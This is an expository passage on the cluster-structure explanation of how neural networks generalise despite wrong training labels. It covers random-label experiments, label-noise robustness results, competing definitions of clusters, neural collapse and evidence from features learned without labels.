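# Cluster-structure explanations of how neural networks generalise from wrong labels

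## Why learning from wrong labels is a puzzle, and the cluster explanation in brief

Neural networks can learn to classify new data correctly when many of their training examples have the wrong label. Some do so even after fitting every wrong label, which classical statistics gives little reason to expect. One explanation is that real inputs fall into clusters whose members share one true label, so a network can learn the clusters and treat the wrong labels as scattered exceptions. This explanation combines four separate claims, any of which could be false.

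### Classifiers, training and label noise

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard collection in this research, holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. Researchers use 50,000 of these, with their labels, as the training set and keep the other 10,000 out of training as the test set. A trained classifier's test error is the share of test images it gets wrong. MNIST, with 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, with more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, also appear below.

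A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss function L, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the training labels. Gradient descent does this in small steps, each of which changes every weight w to w − λ·∂L/∂w, where the learning rate λ sets the step size. Most people use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the derivatives from a small random batch of examples at each step and goes through the training set many times.

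The goal of training a classifier is to label new examples correctly, so low training error alone is not enough. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines a classifier's true risk as the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source as the training data, and the generalisation gap as the difference between that risk and the training error. A classifier overfits when it matches its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. The classical way to prevent this is to limit capacity, roughly the variety of labellings that a family of classifiers can reproduce. Straight lines have little capacity, while polynomials of unlimited degree have infinite capacity.

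Label noise means wrong labels in the training data. Annotators make mistakes, and so do programs that take labels from the text around a web image. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimates that even test sets have wrong labels, with an average of 3.3% across ten widely used datasets and 6% for ImageNet's validation images. Most experiments add artificial noise, because the experimenter then knows every true label. In this report, the noise rate is the fraction of labels that are wrong. Many experimenters instead report the fraction of labels they redraw at random from all the classes, though some of those stay correct by chance. With ten classes, redrawing half the labels makes about 45% of all labels wrong.

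### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with labels drawn entirely at random, keeping the images, architecture and training settings the same. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights for 50,000 images, reached 100% training accuracy both times, even though the random labels had no relation to the images and so gave the network no pattern to learn.

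| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 10.48% |

Every run in the table reached at least 99.8% training accuracy, with no data augmentation and no penalty on large weights. After training on random labels, test accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes, with no settings tuned for the purpose. The CIFAR-10 networks even fitted labels attached to random pixels.

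Zhang and colleagues also tested cases between these extremes, which are closer to ordinary label noise. They redrew each CIFAR-10 label at random with probability p and varied p from 0 to 1. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every value of p, while test error rose steadily with p until it reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At intermediate values, the networks had memorised all the wrong labels and still predicted better than chance.

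### Networks that learn when most labels are wrong

In the design of Zhang and colleagues, more noise means fewer correct labels. To test how much noise a network can tolerate when the number of correct labels stays fixed, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept every correctly labelled example and added α randomly labelled ones for each. A convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image) classified 91% of MNIST test digits correctly at α = 100. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network reached 85% accuracy at α = 10. On ImageNet, an 18-layer network at α = 5 had the right class among its top five predictions 70% of the time.

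In the MNIST experiment, the noisy examples were mostly repeats of the same images, each with one guaranteed correct label and 100 random ones. About ten of the random labels are right by chance, so on average 11 labels in 101 are right, while each of the nine wrong digits appears about ten times. The noise rate is therefore 89%, yet the right label is still narrowly the most common. For a single image, this lead is too small to detect, since chance alone moves each count by about three. Across a thousand pictures of the digit seven, however, the right label appears about 11,000 times and each wrong one about 10,000 times, and chance moves those totals by only about 95. The network therefore has to pool evidence over many similar pictures to find the true label.

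The repeats also mean that no classifier could fit this training set completely, because identical images carry contradictory labels. The result therefore differs from cases where a network memorises its training set and still predicts well. But the result does not depend on the repeats. Test accuracy was essentially the same when Rolnick and colleagues took 2,500 correctly labelled MNIST images and drew the noisy examples from other, unused images.

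With 20 noisy labels per clean one and the noise skewed towards particular wrong digits, accuracy held up until the most common wrong digit was nearly as common as the right one, and then it dropped. Networks also needed more clean labels as noise increased. Reaching 90% accuracy on MNIST took about 2,000 clean labels with 10 noisy labels per clean one, and about 10,000 with 50. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that when wrong labels fall evenly on all K classes, certain networks approach the best achievable accuracy as data grow, provided the noise rate stays below (K − 1)/K. For ten digits that limit is 90%, just above the 89% noise rate in the MNIST experiment.

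How can gradient descent make progress when nine steps in ten respond to a wrong label? Rolnick's team suggested that the errors cancel. Random labels pull the network towards every class about equally, so within a batch their contributions roughly sum to nothing, while the slightly more frequent correct labels all pull the same way. For an infinitely large batch and ten classes, the average loss on an image is proportional to

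−log p(true class) − (α/10) · Σ log p(k),

where p(k) is the probability that the network assigns to class k and the sum runs over all ten. The second term is smallest when all ten probabilities are equal. It therefore makes the network less confident without favouring any wrong class. At α = 100 the lowest total loss comes from giving the true class 11/101 and each other class 10/101, so the top choice is still right. The team trained a small network directly on this formula and its accuracy did not fall as α grew. With real noisy labels, larger batches gave more robustness, as the idea predicts. But errors on different images can cancel only if those images push the weights in similar directions, so the argument already leans on groups of similar inputs.

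### Why capacity cannot account for both

In the classical theory, if a family of classifiers has small enough capacity for its training set, then with high probability all its members at once have a small generalisation gap, whatever the source of the data. In the random-label runs, the small Inception network reached zero training error and about 90% test error, so any bound that covers the whole family and every possible labelling must allow a gap of about 90 points. Such a bound does not help explain why the same network does well on true labels. Rademacher complexity, a standard capacity measure, essentially measures how well a family can match random binary labels, and it is near its maximum for these networks.

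A network with ample room to memorise its training data can still generalise. Such networks produced both the good test results on true labels and the results of Rolnick's team. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes only that bounds based on architecture alone are too weak. Deliberate restraints during training do not explain the generalisation either. The small Inception network scored 89.05% on CIFAR-10 with random cropping and a penalty on large weights, and still reached 85.75% without them. Success and failure differ in how the labels relate to the inputs, and this relation has to combine with some tendency of training to favour one solution that fits the training data over another.

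Wilson (2025) disputes that this is mysterious and, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces the pattern with much older tools. A polynomial of degree 150, with heavier penalties on its higher-order terms, fits simple data smoothly and can also fit pure noise. Wilson concludes that a flexible family of models generalises when it is combined with a preference for simple solutions. This seems right but incomplete. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling a solution simple does not prove that it will predict well, and that doing so hides a substantive assumption. The cluster explanation at least makes its assumption about the data explicit, so researchers can check it.

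### The four premises

1. Inputs form clusters, and the members of a cluster share a true label.
2. Within each cluster, wrong labels are a minority.
3. Training fits what the members of a cluster have in common before it fits individual exceptions.
4. When training later fits the exceptions, predictions elsewhere change little.

The premise about clusters closely resembles the "natural clustering prior" that Carbonnelle (2022) formulates for images in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, under which images fall into many clusters, each cluster contains one class, and a class usually comprises several clusters. The minority premise concerns where the wrong labels are as much as how many there are. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) changed 20% of MNIST's labels in two ways. A network reached almost 100%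 accuracy when the changes were spread at random, but only about 80% when the same number were concentrated in particular groups of images. When there are many classes, the wrong labels don't have to be a minority, because the true label only has to be the most common one, as the MNIST experiment with 89% noise shows.

Suppose a cluster contains ten pictures of ginger cats, two of them mislabelled "dog". The network outputs a single score, which starts at 0 and has a target of +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". Suppose also that early in training the network responds only to what the ten pictures share, so it gives them all the same score. With eight labels at +1 and two at −1, that score settles under squared error at the average label, (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A positive score means "cat", so at this point the network classifies all ten pictures correctly, including the two with wrong labels.

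At a score of 0.6, eight pictures are each 0.4 below their labels and two are each 1.6 above theirs. These errors balance, since 8 × 0.4 = 2 × 1.6, so the shared features can't reduce the loss any further. To fit the two wrong labels, the network must lower those pictures' scores by 1.6 each, using something particular to them, perhaps a fold in a blanket. A new ginger cat without that detail keeps a score near 0.6. If the new picture is similar enough to a mislabelled one to receive more than three-eighths of its correction, the score drops below zero and the network classifies the cat as a dog (ignoring the small upward corrections on the other eight pictures).

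The cluster explanation also covers fully random labels. In that case, no label is the most common in any cluster except by chance, so the network has no shared pattern to learn and every label is an exception. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks which have memorised the same random labels agree on the training images but differ substantially on new images, as expected if nothing in the data determines their labels.

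If training stops early, the explanation needs the first three premises but not the fourth, because the network never fits the exceptions. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved a result of this form for clustered data with a bounded share of wrong labels in each cluster. In their MNIST experiment, a four-layer network stopped after a few passes gave nearly every training image its true label, even when half the labels had been redrawn at random. After 200 passes, the same network had fitted almost all the corrupted labels, and its test accuracy had fallen.

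If training runs to interpolation, the explanation needs the fourth premise as well as the clusters and the minority condition. The order of learning matters less, because the shared pattern only has to survive in the final network, and in some simple models the final solution is the same whatever path training takes. The evidence is mixed. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs while also fitting random cat-or-dog labels on 1,400 pictures of cars. Their larger, deeper networks made the fewest errors on new cats and dogs after fitting every random label, and the same happened when randomly labelled cats and dogs replaced the cars. But in the CIFAR-10 runs of Zhang and colleagues, test error rose steadily with the noise, although the true label should have remained the most common at almost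 every noise level. The shrinking number of correct labels may explain part of that rise, but it can hardly explain a result of Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*. They mislabelled 30% of the dogs in CIFAR-10 as cats and trained a network to interpolation, and it then labelled about 30% of the test dogs as cats. Since 70% of the training dogs had kept their correct label, such errors should have been rare if the fitted exceptions had stayed isolated.

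## What counts as a cluster

Researchers define clusters in several ways, and data can fit one definition but not another. The members of a cluster are almost identical in some models of learning from noisy labels and almost unrelated in others, and a wrong label has very different effects in the two cases.

### The cluster hypothesis

The idea comes from information retrieval, the study of how to find documents that answer a search request. *Automatic Classification*, a chapter of van Rijsbergen's 1979 textbook, calls it the cluster hypothesis: "closely associated documents tend to be relevant to the same requests". One measure of association is cosine similarity. For two documents, it is the number of keywords they share, divided by the square root of the product of their keyword counts. Two documents with ten keywords each and one in common score 1/10. For vectors in general, it is the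 cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The chapter also describes a test that computes, for a given request, the association between every pair of relevant documents and between every relevant document and every irrelevant one. Clustering should help if the first set of values is clearly higher than the second.

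Semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, uses the same idea with classes in place of relevance. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006) states the "cluster assumption" that points in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class. A class may consist of several clusters. Equivalently, the decision boundary, where a classifier's answer changes from one class to another, should run through regions with little data. For example, a handwritten digit on the boundary between 0 and 1 would look like a very elongated zero, which people rarely write.

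Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption*, defines a cluster as a connected region where the density of inputs exceeds a chosen threshold. Two points belong to the same cluster if a chain of short steps links them without leaving the dense region. Such a cluster can be long and curved, with its ends far apart.

Rigollet also allows for noisy labels. An earlier version of the assumption required all points in a cluster to have the same label, which is too strict when labels are partly random. Rigollet requires only that the more probable label be the same throughout the cluster, so any two members' labels are at least as likely to agree as to differ. With two classes and 20% of labels wrong at random, two members' labels agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. The assumption combines the first two premises of the cluster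 explanation, that members share a true label and that only a minority of labels are wrong.

### Tight clusters

Li and colleagues, whose theorem on early stopping appeared above, use a stricter definition based on distance. In their "clusterable dataset":

- Every input is a vector of length 1 and lies within a distance ε₀ of one of K cluster centres, which also have length 1.
- The clusters are of roughly equal size, and all members of a cluster share one true label. A class can contain several clusters.
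- Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and the labels of different classes differ by at least δ. Three classes with labels −1, 0.1 and 1 have δ = 0.9.
- Centres that belong to different classes are at least 2ε₀ apart.

Li and colleagues then allow at most a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster to be wrong. The true label of any input, including a new one, is the label of the nearest centre. The wrong labels do not have to be random, but the limit applies to each cluster separately. With 100 clusters of 100 examples and ρ = 0.1, up to 1,000 labels can be wrong, but no more than ten in any one cluster.

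The definition allows clusters from different classes to touch, because it only requires their centres to be at least 2ε₀ apart. The theorem adds a condition that makes the clusters tight by limiting ε₀ to a small constant times δ/K², and to less if some centres are close together.

Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*, include tightness in their definition of a cluster. If each class has l clusters, the diameter of every cluster must be at most 1/(8l) of the smallest distance between clusters of different classes. With two clusters per class, the gap between classes is at least 16 times the diameter of any cluster. Their model has no wrong labels. They had MNIST in mind, where the digit 1 can be a vertical stroke, a slanted stroke or a stroke with a flag at the top.

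Li and Liang point out that one can always treat each example as its own cluster. Any set of distinct inputs then counts as perfectly clustered, even if its labels are random. So the claim that data are clustered means little unless there are far fewer clusters than examples. This matters even more when labels are noisy, because a mislabelled example alone in its cluster has no neighbours whose correct labels could outweigh its wrong one.

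Allowing several clusters per class also allows classes that no straight line can separate. The standard example is the XOR arrangement, named after the logical operation "exclusive or". Li and colleagues place two clusters with label +1 at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and two with label −1 at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If a line had both +1 centres on one side, the point halfway between them, (0, 0), would be on that side too. But (0, 0) is also halfway between the −1 centres, so they can't both be on the other side.

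In this arrangement, the centres of a class's two clusters have a cosine similarity of −1, while centres from different classes have a cosine similarity of 0. Examples from the same class can therefore be less similar than examples from different classes, so Van Rijsbergen's test would give a poor result if applied to whole classes, even though no cluster mixes classes.

### Diffuse clusters

Most proofs that a network can fit wrong labels and still predict well use a different model, a mixture of two clusters with opposite means. In *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022), each example's true label ỹ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is x = ỹμ + z, where μ is a fixed vector and z is a random vector with mean zero and p independent coordinates. In the simplest case, each coordinate of z follows the standard normal distribution. Some labels are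 then flipped, with a probability that may vary between inputs as long as its average stays below a small constant. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) extends the mixture to random vectors with heavier tails, which produce extreme values more often.

Suppose that p = 1,000,000 and ‖μ‖² = 1,000, where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ. The random part of an input has a squared length of about 1,000,000, so it dwarfs the mean. For two members of the same cluster, μ + z and μ + z′, the inner product is

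‖μ‖² + μ·z + μ·z′ + z·z′.

For two inputs in the same cluster, the first term of the inner product is 1,000 and the others average zero. An input's squared length is about 1,001,000, so the average cosine similarity is 1,000/1,001,000, or about 0.001, which corresponds to an angle of 89.94 degrees. Individual pairs vary a lot because the last term, z·z′, has a standard deviation of √p = 1,000, as large as the average inner product. About one same-cluster pair in six has a negative cosine. Two members of the same cluster are typically 1,414.2 apart, and members of opposite clusters 1,415.6.

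The members of a cluster share a direction. Measured along μ, inputs from one cluster lie near +31.6 and inputs from the other near −31.6, with a standard deviation of only 1, so anyone who knew μ could separate the classes almost perfectly. The average of 100 members of a cluster has an inner product of about 1,000 with a new member, with a standard deviation of about 105, so averaging reveals the signal that was lost in single pairs.

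In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), Liu, Razavian and colleagues picture such clusters as two spheres with centres 2 units apart and radii much larger than 2. On that scale, the clusters in the example above have a radius of about 32.

Under Rigollet's density definition, the mixture model's two clusters count as one. A normal distribution is densest at its centre, but in a million dimensions almost every input lies about 1,000 units away, where the density is far lower. The point halfway between the two centres is only 31.6 units from each, so the density there is much higher than at a typical input, although almost no inputs fall near it. Any density threshold low enough to include typical inputs therefore joins both clusters into one connected region containing both classes.

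Diffuse clusters can also form an XOR arrangement. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) centres one class's clusters at +μ₁ and −μ₁ and the other's at +μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ have equal length and are at right angles. Each cluster has unit variance in every direction, and a constant fraction of the labels are flipped. Li and colleagues use the same pattern of centres with much less spread around each one. Because each class averages to zero, it has no single direction that a linear rule could use, and any linear rule gets about half of new examples wrong. A linear rule can still fit every training label, including the wrong ones, because the training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another.

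### Why tightness decides how easily a wrong label fits

A linear classifier gives each input x the score w·x, where w is the classifier's vector of weights. Adding a multiple of one training input to w changes that input's score, and it changes the score of any other input of equal length by the same amount times the cosine similarity between the two inputs.

In the ginger-cat example, fitting a wrong label meant lowering that picture's score by 1.6, from 0.6 to −1. In the diffuse cluster above, this change lowers another member's score by about 0.0016 on average, which is too little to matter. In a tight cluster with ε₀ = 0.01, any two members are at most 0.02 apart and their cosine is at least 0.9998. The same change lowers the other member's score by almost the full 1.6, so the classifier now also misclassifies the correctly labelled cats as dogs.

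To give two members of the tight cluster scores of +1 and −1, the classifier's weight vector w must turn the distance of 0.02 between them into a difference of 2, so its length must be at least 2/0.02 = 100. Two members of the diffuse cluster, rescaled to length 1, are about 1.41 apart, so a weight vector of length 1.41 is enough.

Li and colleagues prove that if two inputs are within ε₀ of each other and their labels differ by δ, a neural network with one hidden layer can fit both only if its weights move a distance of order δ/ε₀ from their random starting values. In the diffuse model, Frei and colleagues show that the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights are nearly at right angles for different examples, so a step that fits one example barely affects another. Fitting wrong labels in a tight cluster is difficult but usually possible. It is impossible when identical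 inputs have contradictory labels, like the repeated digits in the MNIST experiment of Rolnick's team.

The two models therefore support different parts of the cluster explanation. Tight clusters delay the fitting of wrong labels, which leaves time to stop training early, while diffuse clusters limit the damage from fitting them but may give little or no delay. The network that Xu and colleagues analyse fits every wrong label after a single step of gradient descent, when its predictions on new data are still no better than chance. But Liu and colleagues prove that a linear classifier on two diffuse clusters first makes progress on the true labels and memorises the wrong ones later.

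A theorem about one model cannot simply fill a gap in the other. But real clusters could lie between the two, with cosines well above 0.001 but below 3/8, the value at which fitting one mislabelled cat would make the classifier label a new cat as a dog.

### Margins, surfaces and simple rules

Other kinds of structure can also help a classifier and are easily confused with clusters. A linear classifier has a large margin if the flat boundary between its classes is far from every training input. Data lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, if a few coordinates are enough to describe each input, even though the input consists of many numbers. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* lists the manifold assumption separately from the cluster assumption. A labelling rule is simple if a short description gives the class of every input.

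These made-up data sets separate the four properties:

| Data | Tight clusters | Large margin | Low-dimensional surface | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tiny balls scattered through 50 dimensions, with a coin toss for the class of each ball | Yes | No | No | No |
| Two large solid blocks in 50 dimensions, one per class, with a modest gap between them | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A thin ring in 50 dimensions, cut into 1,000 arcs, with a coin toss for the class of each arc | No | No | Yes | No |
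| A solid 50-dimensional cube, with the left half in one class and the right half in the other | No | No | No | Yes |

The coin-toss balls are ideal for the cluster explanation. A learner can correct wrong labels by majority vote within each ball, but it has to learn each ball's class separately because seeing 999 of them gives no information about the last. The cube has no clusters, and its inputs run right up to the boundary, yet a learner that looks for a dividing plane can find it from noisy labels by pooling evidence across the whole cube. Good predictions from noisy labels are therefore not enough to show that the data have clusters.

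Some of these properties imply others. When there is a large margin between two classes, a simple rule always separates them, because an input's class depends only on which side of a plane it is on. Tight clusters that each contain one class always leave a gap between the classes, though the boundary through that gap may be very complicated. The two solid blocks also count as clusters in Rigollet's sense, because each is a connected dense region. They are not tight, since an input near the gap is closer to some members of the other class than to most members of its own.

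### Clusters in inputs and in learned features

All of these definitions depend on how one measures similarity. Carbonnelle leaves the measure open and requires only that images in a group be more similar to each other "according to some metric" than to images in other groups. One can compare images pixel by pixel, but two photographs of the same cat, taken from slightly different places, can differ in almost every pixel. The alternative is to compare learned features, usually the outputs of a network's second-to-last layer. This represents each image as a list of numbers that training has shaped for the task.

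Learned features often form very tight clusters. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) studies networks that keep training after reaching zero training error. The features of each class gather around the class average until variation within the class is negligible, which the paper calls neural collapse. The class averages also move towards a symmetrical arrangement. The network then simply chooses the class whose average is nearest, as *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) explains. Li and colleagues assign true labels by a very similar rule, but their clusterable dataset can have several centres per class, while collapsed features have only one.

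*On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) describes the collapse as a fall towards zero in the ratio of the variance within classes to the distance between class averages. With the distance squared, this ratio puts tight and diffuse clusters on a single scale. It is 1,000,000/4,000 = 250 for the diffuse example above, and at most 0.0001 for two clusters with ε₀ = 0.01 and centres 1 unit apart. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that the deepest features of real networks usually vary less within a class than those of earlier layers but still vary, so the collapse is incomplete.

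Neural collapse is not evidence that the data already had clusters. Its definition groups examples into classes by their training labels, right or wrong. If a network collapses on data with wrong labels, it groups a cat labelled "dog" with the dogs. Complete collapse would also erase any smaller groups within a class. Carbonnelle argues that such groups are common, and points to CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes, such as orchids and roses, belong to 20 broader ones, such as flowers.

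Clusters can explain how a network overcomes wrong labels only if they exist before the network fits those labels. They could be present in the raw inputs, in the network's features before or early in training, or in the features of another network that never saw the wrong labels. The same images can be clustered in one of these and not in another, so anyone who claims that a data set is clustered has to specify the features as well as the definition of a cluster.

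## Whether real data form clusters that share a label

Carbonnelle's natural clustering prior is the assumption that each cluster of images belongs to a single class. For standard photograph collections, it nearly holds in the features of trained networks, but not in raw pixels.

### How often neighbours share a true label

A direct test is to check whether examples have the same true label as their nearest neighbours. Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, call a dataset clusterable if every example has the same true label as its k nearest neighbours. They need this only for k = 2, which is a weak condition. Groups of three examples with the same true label would satisfy it, and groups that small offer little protection against wrong labels.

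In CIFAR-10, even the training image closest to a test photograph in raw pixels usually has a different label, so a classifier that copies the closest image's label gets fewer than 40% of the test photographs right. The same method gets about 97% right on MNIST, where every digit is centred on a plain background.

Zhu and colleagues looked at learned features instead. They trained a 34-layer network until it fitted nearly all its training labels, and compared images by the cosine similarity of their features just before the final layer. They then counted how many training images had the same true label as their two nearest neighbours. They repeated this with wrong labels on 20% and 40% of the images, choosing the wrong labels partly by what the images looked like.

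| Labels used in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 99.99% | 99.90% |
| 20% wrong | 89.06% | 84.33% |
| 40% wrong | 79.85% | 68.31% |

When they searched for neighbours among 5,000 random images instead of all 50,000, these shares fell by at most 3.5 points. In a sample of one image in ten, the two nearest neighbours are typically about the tenth and twentieth nearest in the full set. The agreement therefore extends well beyond near-duplicates. However, averages like these can fail to reflect unusual images that have no similar images in the set.

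### Clusters that training creates

The 99.99% figure is weak evidence about the data, because the network had already fitted the labels of the same images, and neural collapse alone could have drawn their features together. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) studies the collapse in a model that leaves out the inputs and optimises each example's features directly. Wu and Mondelli (2025) keep the inputs in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* and prove that, in a three-layer network, the features of each class nearly collapse whenever the training loss and its gradient are both small. Clusters in a trained network may therefore result from learning rather than cause it.

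The results with wrong labels partly answer this objection. If training had erased everything from the features except the training label, an image's neighbours would be random images with the same training label. With 20% of the labels in every class wrong, an image and its two neighbours would then all share a true label only about 0.8³ = 51% of the time. The measured share on CIFAR-10 was 89%. With 40% of labels wrong, the figures are 22% and 80%. The features therefore kept a lot of information about the true classes even after the network had fitted the wrong labels. But most of the labels were correct, so the network could have learned the true classes from them.

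Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether a network separates classes that its labels do not distinguish. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five by pairing unrelated ones, such as cats with ships and deer with trucks, and trained an 18-layer network on the five new labels. Its features collapsed into five groups, but each group still contained two distinct subgroups. A clustering algorithm split each group in two without using the original labels, and a linear classifier trained on the ten new groups recovered the original classes of more than 93% of the test images. The same kind of network trained on all ten labels is about as accurate.

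The timing also counts against the objection. Images from the same original class drew together early in training, and the merged classes drew together later. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues randomly split each class into two labels, which resembles label noise because similar images get contradictory labels. At one point in training, the features formed ten clusters that matched the original classes. They collapsed into twenty clusters only after the network had fitted every training label.

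But cats and ships look very different. A network that has to distinguish both from eight other kinds of object might learn separate features for them even if the data had little cluster structure.

### Features learned without labels

A stronger reply comes from networks trained without labels. One way to train them is to make an image's features match those of altered copies, such as cropped or recoloured ones. *SCAN* (2020) applies a standard clustering algorithm to such features. On CIFAR-10, the resulting clusters matched the classes for 65.9% of images, and further training that used each image's neighbours raised this to 87.6%.

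Newer features produce much better clusters. Baydar and Akbas (2025), in *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles*, use features from DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million unlabelled images. They train 50 small classifiers to put each image in the same cluster as its near neighbours, combine the 50 groupings into one, and train a final classifier on the result. The final clusters match the true classes for 99.3% of images on CIFAR-10, 89% on CIFAR-100 and 70.4% on ImageNet. They also found that the closer two neighbours are, the more likely they are to share a label.

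The CIFAR-10 result shows that almost all of the dataset's images fall into groups of a single class, in features learned without labels. The ImageNet result is harder to interpret because the method allows only as many clusters as there are classes. Its score therefore drops both when a cluster mixes two classes, which contradicts the premise, and when a class consists of several clusters, which does not.

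These methods still use some human knowledge of the classes. Baydar and Akbas tell the method how many classes there are and encourage clusters of similar size, which suits these datasets. People also choose which alterations the features should ignore, and this choice reflects what they know about the classes, such as that cropping a picture of a cat doesn't change its class. *SCAN* found that features trained to ignore such alterations gave better neighbours than features from a network trained to predict how far an image had been rotated.

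The label-free results show that the images contain the cluster structure and that a network can find it without labels. But an ordinary network trained on noisy labels starts from random weights, without DINOv2's features, so these results don't show that it finds the structure too. The early clusters that Yang's team observed are better evidence that it does so before it fits every label.

### Clusters within classes

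If a class contains several clusters, a network that learns the clusters should separate them even though they share a label. Carbonnelle tested this by training networks on only the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100 and measuring how well they separated the five subclasses in each. Subclasses such as orchids and roses are harder to separate than cats and ships because they look more alike.

One of the five measures looks for individual neurons that respond to a subclass. It scores a neuron by

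(μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₁ + σ₂),

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of its response to the subclass, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those for the rest of the broad class. Another measure checks whether images are closer to their own subclass than to the others. A third follows the network's confidence along a straight line between two images of the same broad class. If the confidence drops on the way, the network has probably put them in different clusters. The other two need no subclass labels, and measure how much the features vary within a class.

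Carbonnelle trained more than 500 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the broad classes, varying eight settings such as depth and learning rate. Almost all of them fitted their training data. He compared each measure with test accuracy using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. On the broad classes, the five measures scored between 0.48 and 0.73, and using only the most selective neuron for each subclass still gave 0.69. Measures of sharpness, which track how much small changes to the weights increase the loss, scored between 0.37 and 0.47. *Intraclass clustering* (2021), a paper that predates the thesis, draws the same conclusion from four measures.

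These are correlations, as Carbonnelle acknowledges. A change in settings could improve both test accuracy and the separation of subclasses without one causing the other. The separation was also uneven. One neuron sharply distinguished rockets from the rest of their broad class, but very few other subclasses had a neuron that selective.

To find out how the separation arises, Carbonnelle trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on artificial data with 30 known clusters, 15 in each of two classes. Each cluster's centre had 500 coordinates, with a 1 in five that no other centre used and a 0 in the rest. Each input was its cluster's centre plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 in every coordinate. The clusters were diffuse, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.06 between two members of the same cluster.

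Within one of the two classes, training strengthened a neuron's response to the clusters that already activated it most and weakened its response to the others, a pattern the thesis calls winner-take-most. Some neurons came to separate clusters of the same class more strongly than clusters of different classes. Because the neurons started from different random weights, they specialised in different clusters.

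Specialising helps because it reduces noise. A linear rule has to add up all 150 informative coordinates, counting those of one class as positive and those of the other as negative. An input's own cluster contributes 5 to the total, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √150 = 4.9, so the rule is right about 85% of the time. A neuron that uses only one cluster's five coordinates gets the same signal of 5, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.9. The full network classified 96.1% of new examples correctly.

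Carbonnelle attributes the pattern to the examples that a linear rule gets wrong. Once the network has learned the easier examples, these difficult ones make up a growing share of the loss and pull the weights towards the opposite class. The neurons use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, so a neuron learns only from the examples that activate it. Clusters that rarely activate it therefore have little influence on its weights. Consistent with this explanation, the pattern disappeared when Carbonnelle removed ReLU, and when the training data had much less noise and so fewer difficult examples. Accuracy in these tests was between 80% and 84%.

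What the network learns about clusters can also help it learn new labels. It reached 81% accuracy when trained on 1,500 examples alone, and 88% when Carbonnelle first trained it on 15,000 examples from the same clusters, with the clusters assigned to classes at random. When a similar network learned to tell the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, its neurons also separated individual digits. All these networks were shallow, though, and none of the training sets had added label noise.

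### Groups of correlated measurements

Cluster structure can also reduce the number of examples a network needs. Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026) prove this in *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* for a model whose clusters are groups of input coordinates rather than groups of examples. The label depends on N hidden variables, each equal to +1 or −1, and each of the d coordinates is a noisy copy of one of them. In a cell, for instance, a few biological programs may control the activity of thousands of genes.

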